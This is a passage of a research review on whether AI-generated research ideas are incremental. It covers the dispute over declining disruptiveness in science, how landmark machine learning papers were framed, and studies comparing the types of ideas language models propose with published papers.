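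Park, Leahey and Funk had already adjusted for the length of reference lists in several ways in their 2023 study, and still found a decline in disruptiveness. The Economist reports that Petersen's team used its own adjustments and found that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015.

### How the original authors replied

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, argue that Holst's team used worse data than their own original study, which relied on Web of Science, a commercial database. Holst's team did much of their analysis with SciSciNet, a free alternative, where 23.1% of works have a score of 1, compared with 4.3% in Web of Science. About a fifth of the SciSciNet works that Park and colleagues could match to another database were not research. They included editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and several Dr. Seuss books,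 which cite nothing.

Park and colleagues also searched Web of Science for the critics' sample of 100 papers and found 48. Web of Science had the references for 45 of these, and the original study had excluded the other three. The sample is therefore poor evidence of errors in the original data on papers. Some landmark papers also have no references, including Dennis Gabor's 1948 paper on holography, so removing every paper with a perfect score would discard some of the most disruptive work.

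Their main reply uses the critics' own statistical model, which treats works without references separately. In the Web of Science data, a paper's predicted score still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. They compare this drop with the gap between the average paper (0.040) and the average Nobel-winning paper (0.131).

The decline is statistically significant, but with more than 22 million papers even a tiny decline would be, so its size matters more than its significance. A fall of 0.082 is less than a quarter of the original fall of 0.36 in the physical sciences. The model also adjusts for other changes in citation habits, so missing references don't necessarily explain the whole difference. Most of the decline in the original averages seems to depend on how researchers handle the data, but a smaller decline remains after the critics' preferred adjustment.

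For patents, the same model gives a fall of 0.155. This does not answer the criticism from Macher and colleagues, because the test reused the original patent data. Treating patents with no recorded references separately would not fill in the references missing from patents that had lost only some of theirs.

### The dispute in 2026

On 12 August 2026, *Nature* published a version of the critique that Holst's team had first submitted in 2023, with a reply from the original authors. In the title, the team now writes that errors in the data "can partially drive" the measured decline, a more cautious claim than in the 2024 title. Their university, VUB in Brussels, still announced that almost the entire decline disappears after correction, but added that this does not show science becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, announced that the decline remains large.

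Curry and Waltman (2026) write in *Disruption eruption* that the exchange has not settled the matter. They blame part of the confusion on the Web of Science licence, which prevented the original authors from sharing their data. In October, Curry (2026) wrote in *Meta Morsels 3* that he saw signs of a possible compromise. He quotes Funk, who helped invent the index, conceding that citations are "kind of far from the thing that we really want to measure".

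The original team also points to the many other studies that found a decline. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which they wrote with two co-authors, collects 105 studies of trends in disruptiveness, a large majority of which reported a decline. Many of the studies apply versions of the same index to overlapping databases, so they could share the same errors. The more informative ones don't use citations. Bowen and colleagues, for instance, analysed the wording of US patents and found that average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others found declines in car models, Brazilian dance music and Japanese woodblock prints, though these are weak evidence about how researchers choose questions.

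The inventory is not neutral. In discussing exceptions, Wu and colleagues say Macher's team found a rebound in highly disruptive patents after 2008, but they don't mention there that the same work attributes 88% of the original decline in patent disruptiveness to missing citations.

### A low level and a falling trend

Suppose that 85% of the papers in one field were consolidating in both 1980 and 2020, while in another field the share rose from 40% to 60%. Only the second field has become less disruptive, but a model that imitated the papers of 2020 would propose consolidating work more often in the first.

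The critics' corrections may even support the inheritance view, because they mostly lower the disruption scores of older work. With all citations restored, the average patent scored only 0.09 in 1980 and 0.05 in 2010. If missing references inflated the scores of old papers in the same way, disruptive papers were always rare, rather than becoming rare after 1945. A model trained on papers from every decade would then have few disruptive examples from any period in its training data.

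The best available estimate of how many papers are disruptive comes from Li and colleagues (2025), who studied 41 million papers. The share with a disruption score above zero fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020. The errors that Holst's team describe would mainly affect the 1965 figure. The 2020 figure suggests that more than four in five recent papers are not disruptive, as the inheritance view requires.

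Some of those papers may not be consolidating. The formula gives a paper that nobody cites a score of exactly zero if later papers cite its references, so unless researchers exclude such papers, some of the four in five had no measurable influence in either direction. Longer reference lists also lower recent scores, and correcting for them could move some papers above zero.

### Consolidating and incremental work

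Even an accurate count of consolidating papers would not show how many are incremental, because the CD index measures what later researchers cited, not how much a paper changed or which assumptions it kept. Kohn and Sham's method was consolidating because it kept earlier theorems in use, but it was also a large advance. An AI model that proposed a consolidating method of similar value would not be proposing incremental research.

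Important research may usually consolidate earlier work. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026), a blog post about a critique by Jens Newig and 13 co-authors, cites a survey of 761 major breakthroughs, almost all of which developed cumulatively. Newig's team also argue that many high disruption scores don't reflect breakthroughs. Later authors may cite a good review article instead of the original studies, which makes the review look disruptive. An author who gives an old idea a new name and cites few predecessors can also get a high score.

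Newig's team presented these as hypotheses and did not measure how common such cases are. But Leibel and Bornmann (2024), in *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?*, reviewed tests of whether the index measures what it is supposed to and found conflicting results. They consider the original version unsuitable for historical comparisons and some modified versions considerably better.

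The scores are also bunched together. In the figures Park's team used in their reply, a rise of 0.082 would move a paper from the middle of the ranking to the 93rd percentile. A small error in the citation records could therefore move a paper past a large part of the literature. The index may still be useful for comparing large groups of papers, but it is a poor measure of how ambitious any one paper is.

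### Disruptiveness within machine learning

Few studies apply the index to machine learning, and they disagree about the trend. Wu and colleagues report that Xuli Tang and colleagues (2024) found AI papers became more disruptive after 2014, while Cao and Cai (2026) found AI patents became less disruptive over the past two decades in nearly all subfields. Jurowetzki and colleagues (2025) studied 1.7 million AI papers and found that researchers produced less disruptive work after moving from universities to industry. Wu and colleagues note that the exceptions to the general decline often come from young or fast-changing fields.

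These findings don't give the share of machine learning papers that are consolidating, so, like the evidence on reviewing, they leave the literature's composition unsettled. Disruptiveness could have risen after 2014 even if nearly every paper in the field is consolidating, and it could have declined in patents even if many of them are still disruptive.

Citations to shared benchmarks can also lower a disruptive paper's index. Suppose a team abandons an assumption that every image classifier has relied on, tests the new design on CIFAR-10 and cites the source of that dataset. Ten later papers adopt the design and cite it, and all ten also cite the dataset because they report results on CIFAR-10. Another 990 papers cite the dataset but not the new design. The index is (0 − 10) / 1,000, or −0.01, even if the design has replaced every earlier classifier.

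A paper that added one small component to an old classifier could get the same score. Some researchers prefer a variant of the index that leaves out group R, but both papers would score −1 on it. Any reference that nearly everyone cites, such as the paper for a common training method or software library, would have a similar effect. A field that relies on shared datasets and tools could therefore look consolidating even if its ideas changed quickly.

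Researchers could reduce this problem by removing citations to datasets, benchmarks and standard tools before calculating the index. If most machine learning papers still scored below zero, that would be better evidence that they build on particular earlier methods, though it would not show that the changes were small.

### AI tools and the range of topics

AI may also be changing which questions scientists study. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in *Nature* in 2026, Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, using a language model to identify those that used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI use was associated with scientists studying a 4.6% narrower range of topics and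 engaging 22% less with one another's work.

Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws scientists towards questions with plenty of data, which tend to be in established areas. The differences between individual scientists may partly reflect who chose to use AI, since productive, well-resourced researchers might have adopted it first. The narrowing also differs from a fall in disruptiveness, because a scientist can overturn a theory within a crowded topic or do routine work on a neglected one.

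Most of the AI in their data analysed measurements or made predictions for scientists who had already chosen a question. Using these tools can therefore narrow the literature even if no model ever proposes a research idea. If future models train on that literature, they will see fewer topics, and researchers making a later comparison might blame the models for a narrowing that began when scientists moved towards topics with plentiful data.

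## How landmark machine learning papers were framed when first published

Citations show how later researchers used a paper, but not how its authors first presented it. A model that learns to write proposals from papers learns from that presentation. If researchers usually announced their breakthroughs as better benchmark scores, a proposal in the same form could still be ambitious.

### Seven papers chosen by awards and citations

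It is easy to find a famous paper that looked routine at first and another that looked revolutionary, so a fair comparison needs a rule for choosing examples. NeurIPS gives a Test of Time Award each year, usually to one paper from its conference ten years earlier. The winners from 2022 to 2025 were:

- AlexNet, a network that classifies photographs, which Agarwal, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Awards*, say the programme chairs chose unanimously
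- word2vec, a method for representing words as lists of numbers, announced in Globerson, Saenko and colleagues (2023), *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards*
- generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce images, and sequence-to-sequence learning, a method used for translation, both announced in Belgrave, Fan and colleagues (2024), *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards*
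- Faster R-CNN, which locates objects in images, chosen by NeurIPS (2025)

The sixth paper in the table, which introduced the very deep image classifier ResNet, was chosen for its citation rank. Victoria Bela of the *South China Morning Post* reports that an analysis by *Nature* found it to be the most cited paper of the century. The seventh paper introduced the Transformer in 2017. It is too recent for the ten-year award, but is included because current language models are built on the Transformer and the paper's reviews are public.

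Two of the scores are in BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a program's translations match human ones.

| Paper and first conference | Main claim | Score in the abstract | Stated ambition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, NeurIPS 2012 | A large network classifies photographs far better than earlier methods | 15.3% error in a contest, against 26.2% for the runner-up | Larger networks, eventually for video |
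| word2vec, NeurIPS 2013 | Changes to an existing model give better word representations, faster | None | Represent phrases as well as words |
| GANs, NeurIPS 2014 | Two networks can learn by competing with each other | None | Show the potential of the approach |
| Sequence-to-sequence, NeurIPS 2014 | A general method can turn one sequence into another | 34.8 BLEU, against 33.3 for a standard system | Other problems involving sequences |
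| Faster R-CNN, NeurIPS 2015 | A small network removes a bottleneck in object detection | Best published accuracy, at five images a second | Detection in real time |
| ResNet, CVPR 2016 | A shortcut makes very deep networks easier to train | 3.57% error and first place in a contest | Uses beyond vision |
| Transformer, NeurIPS 2017 | Translation does not need recurrent networks | 28.4 BLEU, more than 2 above the previous best | Images, audio and video |

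Five of the seven abstracts contain a benchmark score, and in four of those the authors claim a best result or first place. Most of these landmark papers therefore looked like benchmark papers, although some of the gains were large. AlexNet, for example, made 42% fewer errors than the runner-up.

Faster R-CNN is perhaps the closest to the typical machine learning paper. According to its abstract, which appears on NeurIPS's *Test of Time Award* page, earlier work had made the rest of object detection so fast that suggesting where objects might be had become the bottleneck. Faster R-CNN replaced that step with a network that shared most of its computation with the detector.

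The paper that introduced GANs is the clearest exception. Ian Goodfellow and his co-authors proposed training one network to produce images and another to tell them from real ones. They said they were not claiming to produce better images than existing methods.

Choosing landmark papers by their Test of Time awards probably favours benchmark results. For its 2020 award, NeurIPS (2020) began with the 12 most cited papers from about a decade earlier, and researchers cite the methods they use. A paper that raised a new question might influence the field just as much but collect fewer citations. The ten-year wait also excludes work such as "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020), which measured how language models improve with size, data and computation instead of trying to beat a benchmark score.

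### Scores as evidence for a larger claim

AlexNet's benchmark score was evidence for an idea that readers would otherwise have dismissed, rather than the purpose of the paper. Most computer vision researchers in 2012 believed that people had to design vision systems by hand, using detailed knowledge of the task. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, AlexNet's creators recall that the leading vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators. By their account, the reviewers thought that a neural network could offer no insight into how to design a vision system.

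A sceptic had told Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's creators, that persuading the field would take results on the real-world datasets its researchers used. ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs, made such results possible. AlexNet's result in the ImageNet contest was the most persuasive argument available for the larger claim that a network could learn to recognise objects from labelled examples alone.

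Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) reported their error rates in the abstract. More importantly, they wrote in the introduction that their experiments suggested the results would improve with faster processors and larger datasets. By 2015, better hardware, deeper networks and other advances had cut the error rate by a further factor of three.

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), which introduced ResNet, began with the puzzle that adding layers to a network could make it fit its training data worse, even though the new layers could have passed their input on unchanged. A plain network with 34 layers had a higher training error than one with 18, and it also misclassified more new images (28.5% against 27.9%).

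The researchers suspected that layers have trouble learning to leave their input alone, so they made this the default. If x is the input to a few layers and F(x) is what those layers compute, the output becomes

y = F(x) + x

The layers can now pass the input on unchanged just by learning to output zero. With this shortcut, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%, while the 18-layer network's stayed at 27.9%.

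In the 2015 ResNet paper, "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition", He and colleagues found that deep networks failed in a way they should not have, proposed a cause and showed that removing it helped. A brief description would make the paper sound routine if it mentioned only that they added a component to a standard network and won a contest. The component added no parameters, and other researchers had used similar shortcuts long before. For a careful reader in 2015, the explanation of the failure was better evidence of the paper's importance than the contest score. He and colleagues expected the principle to apply outside vision, and two years later the Transformer used the same kind of shortcut around each of its main components.

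### Word2vec, which a reviewer called incremental

The word2vec paper, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), fits the definition of incremental research best. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues described their contribution as "several improvements" to the existing Skip-gram model, which learns a list of numbers for each word by predicting the words around it.

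One improvement was to skip many occurrences of very common words, which made training faster and the results better. Another, negative sampling, replaced a calculation involving the whole vocabulary with the simpler task of telling a word's real neighbours from a few random words. A third was to treat common phrases as single units, because the meanings of "air" and "Canada" don't combine to give the meaning of "Air Canada".

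The reviews, which NeurIPS has made public, were mostly positive, but none of the three reviewers described the paper as a landmark. One recommended acceptance but called its contributions "incremental extensions" and not "significantly original". Another found the improvements "somewhat ad-hoc". The third thought faster training was enough to justify the paper.

All three were interested in the odd fact that adding and subtracting the word representations gave meaningful results. For example, subtracting "Czech" from "koruna" gives roughly the same numbers as subtracting "Japan" from "yen". One reviewer complained that the paper included no attempt to explain this.

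Two reviewers thought a table comparing the new representations with older ones was unfair because the new model had learned from much more text, up to 30 times as much by one reviewer's estimate. They were right that the table did not show which model learned more from the same text. The authors replied that they had wanted to show their method was so much faster that it could learn from far more text.

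When the paper received an award ten years later, Globerson and colleagues praised it for demonstrating "the power of learning from large amounts of unstructured text". This was very close to what the reviewers had objected to. The authors had made the point most clearly in their reply to the reviewers, but emphasised speed and quality in the abstract.

### The Transformer, whose importance a reviewer recognised

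In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) also promised better results with less training, but they changed much more. The best translation programs of the time mostly used recurrent networks, and many also had attention, a mechanism that lets a network draw directly on any other word in the sentence. Vaswani and colleagues kept attention and removed the recurrent network.

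"Attention Is All You Need" explained in its introduction why replacing recurrence with attention might matter. A recurrent network needs more steps for a longer sentence, and each step must wait for the previous one to finish. An attention layer connects all the words in a fixed number of steps, so a computer can do most of the work in parallel.

The improvement in scores was good but uneven. On German, the larger Transformer beat the best earlier result by about 2 points. On French it scored 41.8, half a point above the best earlier system, which combined several models. The researchers estimated that training the larger Transformer took about a fiftieth of the computation that system needed. The smaller Transformer scored 38.1 on French, below every earlier system in the comparison. A reader who looked only at that score might have concluded that a model based on attention alone could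 not match earlier systems.

NeurIPS (2017) published three reviews of this paper too. The first reviewer found none of the techniques "strikingly novel in themselves", but called the combination a major achievement and expected it to affect language research almost immediately. The second described the architecture as entirely new, put the improvement at about one BLEU point and asked for tests of statistical significance. The third gave a short, favourable summary of a method for machine translation.

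The first reviewer had spent a long time rebuilding the system and reported that it was "already the talk of the community", with many people trying to reproduce it. So at least one person recognised the paper's importance before the conference, but partly from evidence outside the paper. The manuscript alone would not have given a language model any information about other researchers' reaction.

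Even the Transformer's inventors do not seem to have foreseen its main use. "Attention Is All You Need" lists plans to apply the model to images, audio and video, and to make its output less sequential, but not to train it on general text to build an all-purpose assistant.

Word2vec and the Transformer are very different by the usual definition of incremental research. Mikolov and colleagues kept nearly all of an existing model, while Vaswani and colleagues discarded a part that almost everyone else used. Yet both groups claimed higher quality and faster training in their abstracts, and neither claim shows which kind of change they made.

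### What later writers added

Models are also trained on what people wrote about these papers afterwards. In 2012, AlexNet's creators concluded that a large network could achieve "record-breaking results" on a difficult dataset. In a 2017 prologue to the paper, they wrote that it had "triggered an overdue paradigm shift in computer vision". In a review article, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton annotated their reference to the paper, calling it a breakthrough that led vision researchers to adopt deep learning rapidly.

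The text written about a landmark paper can be far longer than the paper itself. Other researchers had cited word2vec more than 40,000 times by 2023. If each citation were a single 20-word sentence, together they would come to 800,000 words, more than a hundred times the length of the paper. Most of these researchers probably wrote only that they used the method, but a model could learn from the number of citations alone that the paper mattered.

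Retrospectives can also explain why a paper mattered. In the prologue, AlexNet's creators argue that general learning procedures gain more from additional data and computation than methods that require careful design by hand. A model could apply that lesson to a new proposal, but knowing that AlexNet won a contest is little help in judging other work.

However, people who write about a success afterwards tend to simplify it. Mikolov and colleagues began the abstract of their 2013 paper by describing the Skip-gram model as already existing, and one reviewer cited the earlier paper that proposed it. The award announcement by Globerson and colleagues says that the 2013 paper "introduced" word2vec, which merges proposing the method with improving it. A model that learned from the announcement might conclude that landmark papers introduce complete new methods, although this one made an existing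 method faster and better.

Agarwal and colleagues write that AlexNet was presented in 2012 as the first convolutional network trained on the ImageNet challenge. In its list of contributions, the AlexNet paper claimed only that the network was one of the largest convolutional networks to date and had achieved by far the best results.

These accounts also come partly from the people they praise. Hinton helped write the AlexNet paper, the prologue and the review article. The accounts may still be accurate, but models learn the field's history largely from researchers whose ideas succeeded, and those researchers may not mention equally promising ideas that failed.

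### Telling a breakthrough from a routine gain

The papers that introduced AlexNet, ResNet and the Transformer each proposed a new method and tested it on a benchmark. A large number of AI proposals in this form would therefore not be enough to show that models learned to be incremental from the typical paper. Researchers would also have to check which assumptions each proposal keeps. In 2016, "Translate without a recurrent network and compare the BLEU scores" would have counted as a typical benchmark proposal, although it dropped an assumption that most of the field shared.

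If breakthroughs and routine papers look alike, a model cannot learn to tell them apart by their form. How alike they look depends on how routine papers are written. Suppose that one paper in 1,000 becomes a landmark, and that 70% of landmark papers report a benchmark gain in the abstract. The table shows how much a reported gain would change a paper's chance of becoming a landmark, depending on what share of the other papers also report one.

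| Share of other papers reporting a benchmark gain | Chance for a paper that reports one | Chance for a paper that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.14% | 0.06% |
| 70% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 90% | 0.08% | 0.30% |

Papers that report a benchmark gain could be slightly more likely, slightly less likely or just as likely to become landmarks as papers that don't. In every row, fewer than 1% of the papers of either kind would become landmarks.

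Seven famous papers can't show which row is closest to the truth. A proper study would have people classify the abstracts of all the papers from one conference, such as NeurIPS 2013, without knowing which papers later became famous. It could also count how often reviewers called forgotten papers incremental. The remark about word2vec would be ordinary if reviewers said this about most papers, but a more striking case of missing a paper's importance if they rarely said it.

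Some of the difference between a landmark paper and a routine one also emerges only after publication. Researchers who saw AlexNet's results in 2012 were impressed but debated whether the approach would work on other tasks, such as locating objects. Other groups answered that question by testing the approach over the next year or two, so neither a person nor a model could have found the answer in the original paper.

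A model can learn from later text which papers proved important, and developers can teach this more directly by training on citation counts. But the model may simply memorise that AlexNet and the Transformer were important. To test whether it has learned something more general, researchers could train a model on text up to a fixed date, including retrospectives on older papers, and ask it to pick out the future landmarks among papers published just afterwards. Comparing it with a second model trained on the same text without the retrospectives would show how much they helped.

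## Whether AI proposals have the same mix of ideas as published papers

If models propose incremental research because they learned from typical papers, the most common type of published paper should be at least as common among their proposals. Chen and colleagues ran the largest direct test of this. They gave nine models the earlier work behind 11,683 published papers, then sorted the models' ideas and the published ones by type. The models' ideas were concentrated in one type, but it was a type that researchers seldom choose.

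### How the comparison worked

About half of the papers (5,994) came from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and the rest from *Nature Communications*, a journal that covers the natural sciences. A language model extracted each paper's main idea and rewrote it as a short proposal, with a motivation (why the study is needed) and a method (how it contributes). It then identified the four to eight earlier works that most directly shaped the idea. It left out textbook classics, papers the authors used only for comparison, and any work they probably didn't need to read to have the same idea.

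Each of the nine models received the titles and abstracts of these earlier works and wrote one proposal. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several smaller open ones.

To sort the ideas, Chen and colleagues drew up seven labels for motivation and seven for method, based on advice that US government agencies publish on research proposals and research gaps. The motivation labels are a contradiction, a missing explanation, overly narrow assumptions, missing evidence, separate literatures that need connecting, a risk of failure, and a shortage of resources. The method labels are synthesis, extension to wider conditions, improving robustness, formal theory, systematic measurement, building a system, and optimisation.

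GPT-5.4-mini, one of the nine models, assigned the labels. Two of the researchers checked 150 of its decisions and agreed with nearly all of them. That check was probably too lenient, because they could see the model's label before judging it and had used the same 150 papers to refine the labels.

### Measuring the difference between two mixes

Total variation distance is the share of one collection that would have to change type to match another. If P(c) and Q(c) are the shares of type c in the two collections, then

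TVD = ½ × Σ |P(c) − Q(c)|

where the sum runs over all the types. Identical mixes have a distance of 0, and mixes with no type in common have a distance of 1.

Normalised entropy measures how evenly a collection is spread over k possible types:

H = −Σ P(c) log P(c) / log k

It is 1 if every type is equally common and 0 if all the ideas are the same type. The table applies both measures to invented figures.

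| | Published papers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark gain | 50% | 80% | 15% |
| Analysis | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Connection | 20% | 5% | 80% |
| Distance from published papers | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

For Model A, the differences are 30, 15 and 15 points, and half their sum is 30 points, or 0.30. The models are equally narrow, so they have the same entropy, but Model A exaggerates the most common type of paper and Model B exaggerates the rarest. The strong form of the inheritance view predicts a result like Model A's.

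### What the models proposed

The real models looked more like Model B. The table gives the range across all nine.

| Source of ideas | Motivated by connecting literatures | Synthesis as method | Entropy of motivations | Entropy of methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, all fields | 12.1% | 5.1% | 0.926 | 0.920 |
| Models, all fields | 47.1–64.2% | 22.5–38.7% | 0.550–0.758 | 0.723–0.879 |
| Published, machine learning | 14.0% | 6.6% | 0.952 | 0.968 |
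| Models, machine learning | 58.7–82.3% | 35.5–59.9% | 0.383–0.699 | 0.641–0.896 |
| Published, *Nature Communications* | 10.2% | 3.4% | 0.822 | 0.790 |
| Models, *Nature Communications* | 24.3–54.2% | 8.8–19.5% | 0.528–0.728 | 0.565–0.741 |

Across all fields, Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to the published mix of motivations, with a distance of 0.348. More than a third of its ideas would still have needed a different type of motivation to match that mix. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest on methods, with a distance of 0.211. In machine learning alone, the distances ranged from 0.447 to 0.683 for motivations and from 0.288 to 0.533 for methods.

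Chen and colleagues also had a language model restate each published idea, and each idea from Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in one general sentence. They then recorded each sentence's main verb. "Integrate" was the main verb for 34.2% of the model ideas and 2.35% of the published ones, and "unify" for 8.2% and 1.9% respectively. "Replace" was about ten times as common among the published ideas, as was "decouple", meaning to separate two things that earlier researchers had treated as one (2.33% against 0.21%).

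The models' ideas were usually less specific than the published ones, but this doesn't seem to explain the difference in type. On a 0-to-3 scale of how precisely an idea identifies the obstacle it addresses, Claude's ideas averaged 2.60 and the published ideas averaged 2.56, yet 58.7% of Claude's machine learning ideas set out to connect separate literatures.

The preference for ideas motivated by connection grew when two models worked from summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts. Such ideas rose from 456 to 551 per 1,000 for Qwen3-8B and from 489 to 521 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

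### What this means for the inheritance view

The machine learning figures contradict the strong form of the view more directly than Chen and colleagues point out. Because the shares in each collection add up to 100%, a model's total excess over the published shares equals its total shortfall, and the total variation distance equals either one. Connection made up 82.3% of GPT-OSS-120B's motivations and 14.0% of those in published papers, an excess of 68.3 points. The model's total variation distance was 0.683, so no other motivation had a larger share in its proposals than in published papers.

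The same calculation works, to within rounding, for eight of the nine models. The exception, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had about one percentage point of excess outside connection. Connection accounts for 14.0% of published motivations, so it can't be the most common of the seven, which must account for at least a seventh (14.3%). The eight models therefore proposed the most common motivation no more often than researchers did.

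Plain imitation doesn't fit these figures either, or the difference between the two groups of papers. Published motivations were more varied in machine learning than in *Nature Communications*, but for eight of the nine models, the proposals' motivations were less varied in machine learning.

The proposals could still be incremental. Someone who integrates two methods often keeps the assumptions of both, while someone who replaces or decouples part of a method may have to give one up. The Transformer's inventors, for example, replaced the recurrent network. By the usual definition of incremental research, models that integrate far more and replace far less than the papers they learned from might make proposals that are more incremental than those papers, even though they do not copy the most common type of paper. But many replacements are routine, and the labels do not record the size of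 a change.

### Whether the request produced the connections

The word "synthesize" in the instructions may have encouraged the models to look for connections, so Chen and colleagues tried replacing it with "describe". Across the 11,683 sets of earlier papers, connections fell from 5,807 to 5,247 for Qwen3-8B but rose from 6,094 to 6,368 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The word itself therefore matters little, but the new version still gave the models several papers and asked them to analyse the papers for gaps, so the request as a whole could still have encouraged connections.

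Models also narrow their suggestions when they receive no papers. In *Thinking Like a Scientist*, Carlon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) gave three models the research questions of 1,000 recent computer science papers and asked how to investigate them. They then counted which AI models the papers and the suggestions proposed to use in experiments. The choices in the papers were as varied as if 1,232 models had been equally common, compared with between 59 and 96 for the suggestions. Many of the models missing from the suggestions appeared in only one paper, so nobody could be expected to guess them from the research question. Still, the three models' preferences were generally more similar to one another's than to the papers'.

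This looks more like the exaggeration that the inheritance view predicts, but it concerns tools. Carlon and colleagues supplied the research questions and did not count connections, so their results don't show whether models would favour connection without a set of papers to connect.

### Whether the labels hide the typical paper

None of the fourteen labels means "reports a gain on a benchmark". A researcher who adds a component to an image classifier and gains 0.4 points might describe the motivation as a risk of failure or a shortage of resources, and the method as optimisation or making something more robust. The kind of paper that the argument calls typical could therefore be spread over several labels, and the entropy figures suggest that it is. With seven types, an entropy of 0.968 is possible only if no type makes up more than about 28% of the total, so by these labels machine learning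 has no dominant kind of method for a model to copy.

A model might propose integrating two techniques and end the proposal with a plan to beat the best score on a benchmark. Chen and colleagues would count this as a synthesis, although it is structured like a typical machine learning paper.

Zhong and colleagues used a label closer to that form, sorting AI proposals and papers from 2026 into five types of contribution: methods, analyses, artifacts (such as datasets and software), theory and position papers. A method paper offers a new or modified technique that improves how a task is done or makes it possible. Their agents searched the earlier literature themselves, and the simplest condition gave them only a research area.

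The AI proposals generally contained very little theory and a larger share of methods than the 2026 papers did, especially in machine learning systems and world models. At least 99% of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's proposals were methods in every area and condition. This supports the inheritance view, although a method paper need not be incremental, since AlexNet and the Transformer would both count as methods.

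In automated research, the area that studies AI scientists, two of the six models proposed more artifacts than people did. The most common combination of task and technique in that area's 2026 papers was building a benchmark to test agents, which made up 2.3% of all combinations. It made up 7.7% in DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals when the model was given only the area. A model that exaggerates whatever is common in each field would produce this pattern. But the share fell to 1.9% when DeepSeek's agents received assigned topics and could read one another's proposals, so the high share depended heavily on the information they had.

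The two sets of results are compatible, because a proposal can be a new method motivated by a connection between two literatures. Models may copy and exaggerate the form of the typical paper while giving an unusual reason for the work. If so, whether they "propose the typical paper" depends on whether a researcher labels the form of the proposal or the reason for it.

The choice of labels also changes the published shares. *Sci-Reasoning* (Liu, Harmon and Zhang, 2026) sorted 3,819 papers that the three main machine learning conferences had selected for special presentation into 15 patterns of thinking. The second most common, "cross-domain synthesis", or importing ideas from other fields, accounted for 18.0% of the papers, compared with the 6.6% that Chen and colleagues labelled as synthesis. The higher figure may partly reflect the procedure, since a language model classified the papers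 from narratives it had written about how each one built on earlier work. But even 18.0% is about half the lowest share of synthesis among the nine models' machine learning proposals.

### Whether the connections are mostly wording

Authors often introduce a paper by saying that it brings together two lines of work that developed separately, even when the contribution is one new component. A model that learned to write motivations from such introductions would often use the same language.

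The comparison may have kept that language in the models' proposals but not in the published papers. The extraction prompt for the papers asked for the innovation, the departure from earlier work and the key insight, which would tend to remove an introduction's framing. The proposals went to the labeller as written. If this is the explanation, the models did imitate the literature, specifically the way authors introduce their work.

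An experiment on how models use the papers they are given provides some support for this. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) had open models write machine learning ideas from sets of eight papers. They then removed one paper at a time and measured how much the model's probabilities for the same text changed. For each part of an idea, they treated the paper whose removal changed the probabilities most as the leading source.

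Each idea had four parts: motivation, core idea, approach and validation plan. In 39.5% of ideas, the same paper had the most influence on all four parts, and in 79.3%, no more than two papers accounted for the most influence across the four parts. Models may therefore be relying mainly on one paper even when an idea is presented as bringing a literature together. But two papers are enough for a real connection, and a paper can contribute without being the most influential. The order of the papers also affected the result, since the first one shown received 21.7% to 34.5% of the measured influence, when an equal share would have been 12.5%. Wang and colleagues did not label the ideas by type, so their results can't show whether ideas presented as connecting papers drew on more papers than the rest.

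Wording can't easily explain the whole difference, because the models also chose synthesis as their method far more often than researchers did and hardly ever proposed replacing anything. The simplest check would be to run the models' proposals through the same extraction as the published papers before labelling them. A second check would be to label the papers' original introductions and see how much the 14.0% rises.

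### Does longer reasoning narrow or widen the range?

In tests by Chen and colleagues, extended reasoning made connection an even more common motivation for ideas. The range of motivations narrowed, with entropy falling from 0.658 to 0.481 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.683 to 0.620 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With extended reasoning, 85.9% of Qwen's machine learning ideas were motivated by connection. But in their study of null hypotheses, Bao and colleagues found that models that reason at length produced hypotheses as varied as those of human authors, while other models' hypotheses were less varied.

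*On the Effects of Reasoning Effort and Prompt-Based Diversification on Scientific Ideation* also reports that reasoning increases variety. Three leading models generated more than 300,000 ideas, each from a keyword. The study compared ideas by embedding distance, which measures how different two texts are using numerical representations of their meaning. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased the average distance between ideas for the same keyword by 13% to 36%.

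The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. If a model writes ten proposals that each connect a different pair of topics, the texts will be far apart in meaning, but all ten will be of the same type, so the entropy of types will be zero. Longer reasoning could therefore widen the range of topics while narrowing the range of types. Even the models whose hypotheses were as varied as those of the authors proposed fewer null hypotheses than the authors did, which shows that this kind of gap is possible.

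The input the models received probably matters too. Bao and colleagues supplied a puzzle that already established why a study was needed, whereas Chen and colleagues let the model choose the reason. A model that reasons for longer about six related abstracts has more time to look for links between them. With only a keyword, it has no papers to link and may consider more distant possibilities. Supplying papers can narrow a model's ideas even when variety is measured by embedding distance. Wang and colleagues found that ideas written from the same eight papers were 5.6% to 17.9% less varied than ideas written from the topic alone. To learn whether longer reasoning strengthens this effect, researchers would have to vary the reasoning effort both with and without the papers.

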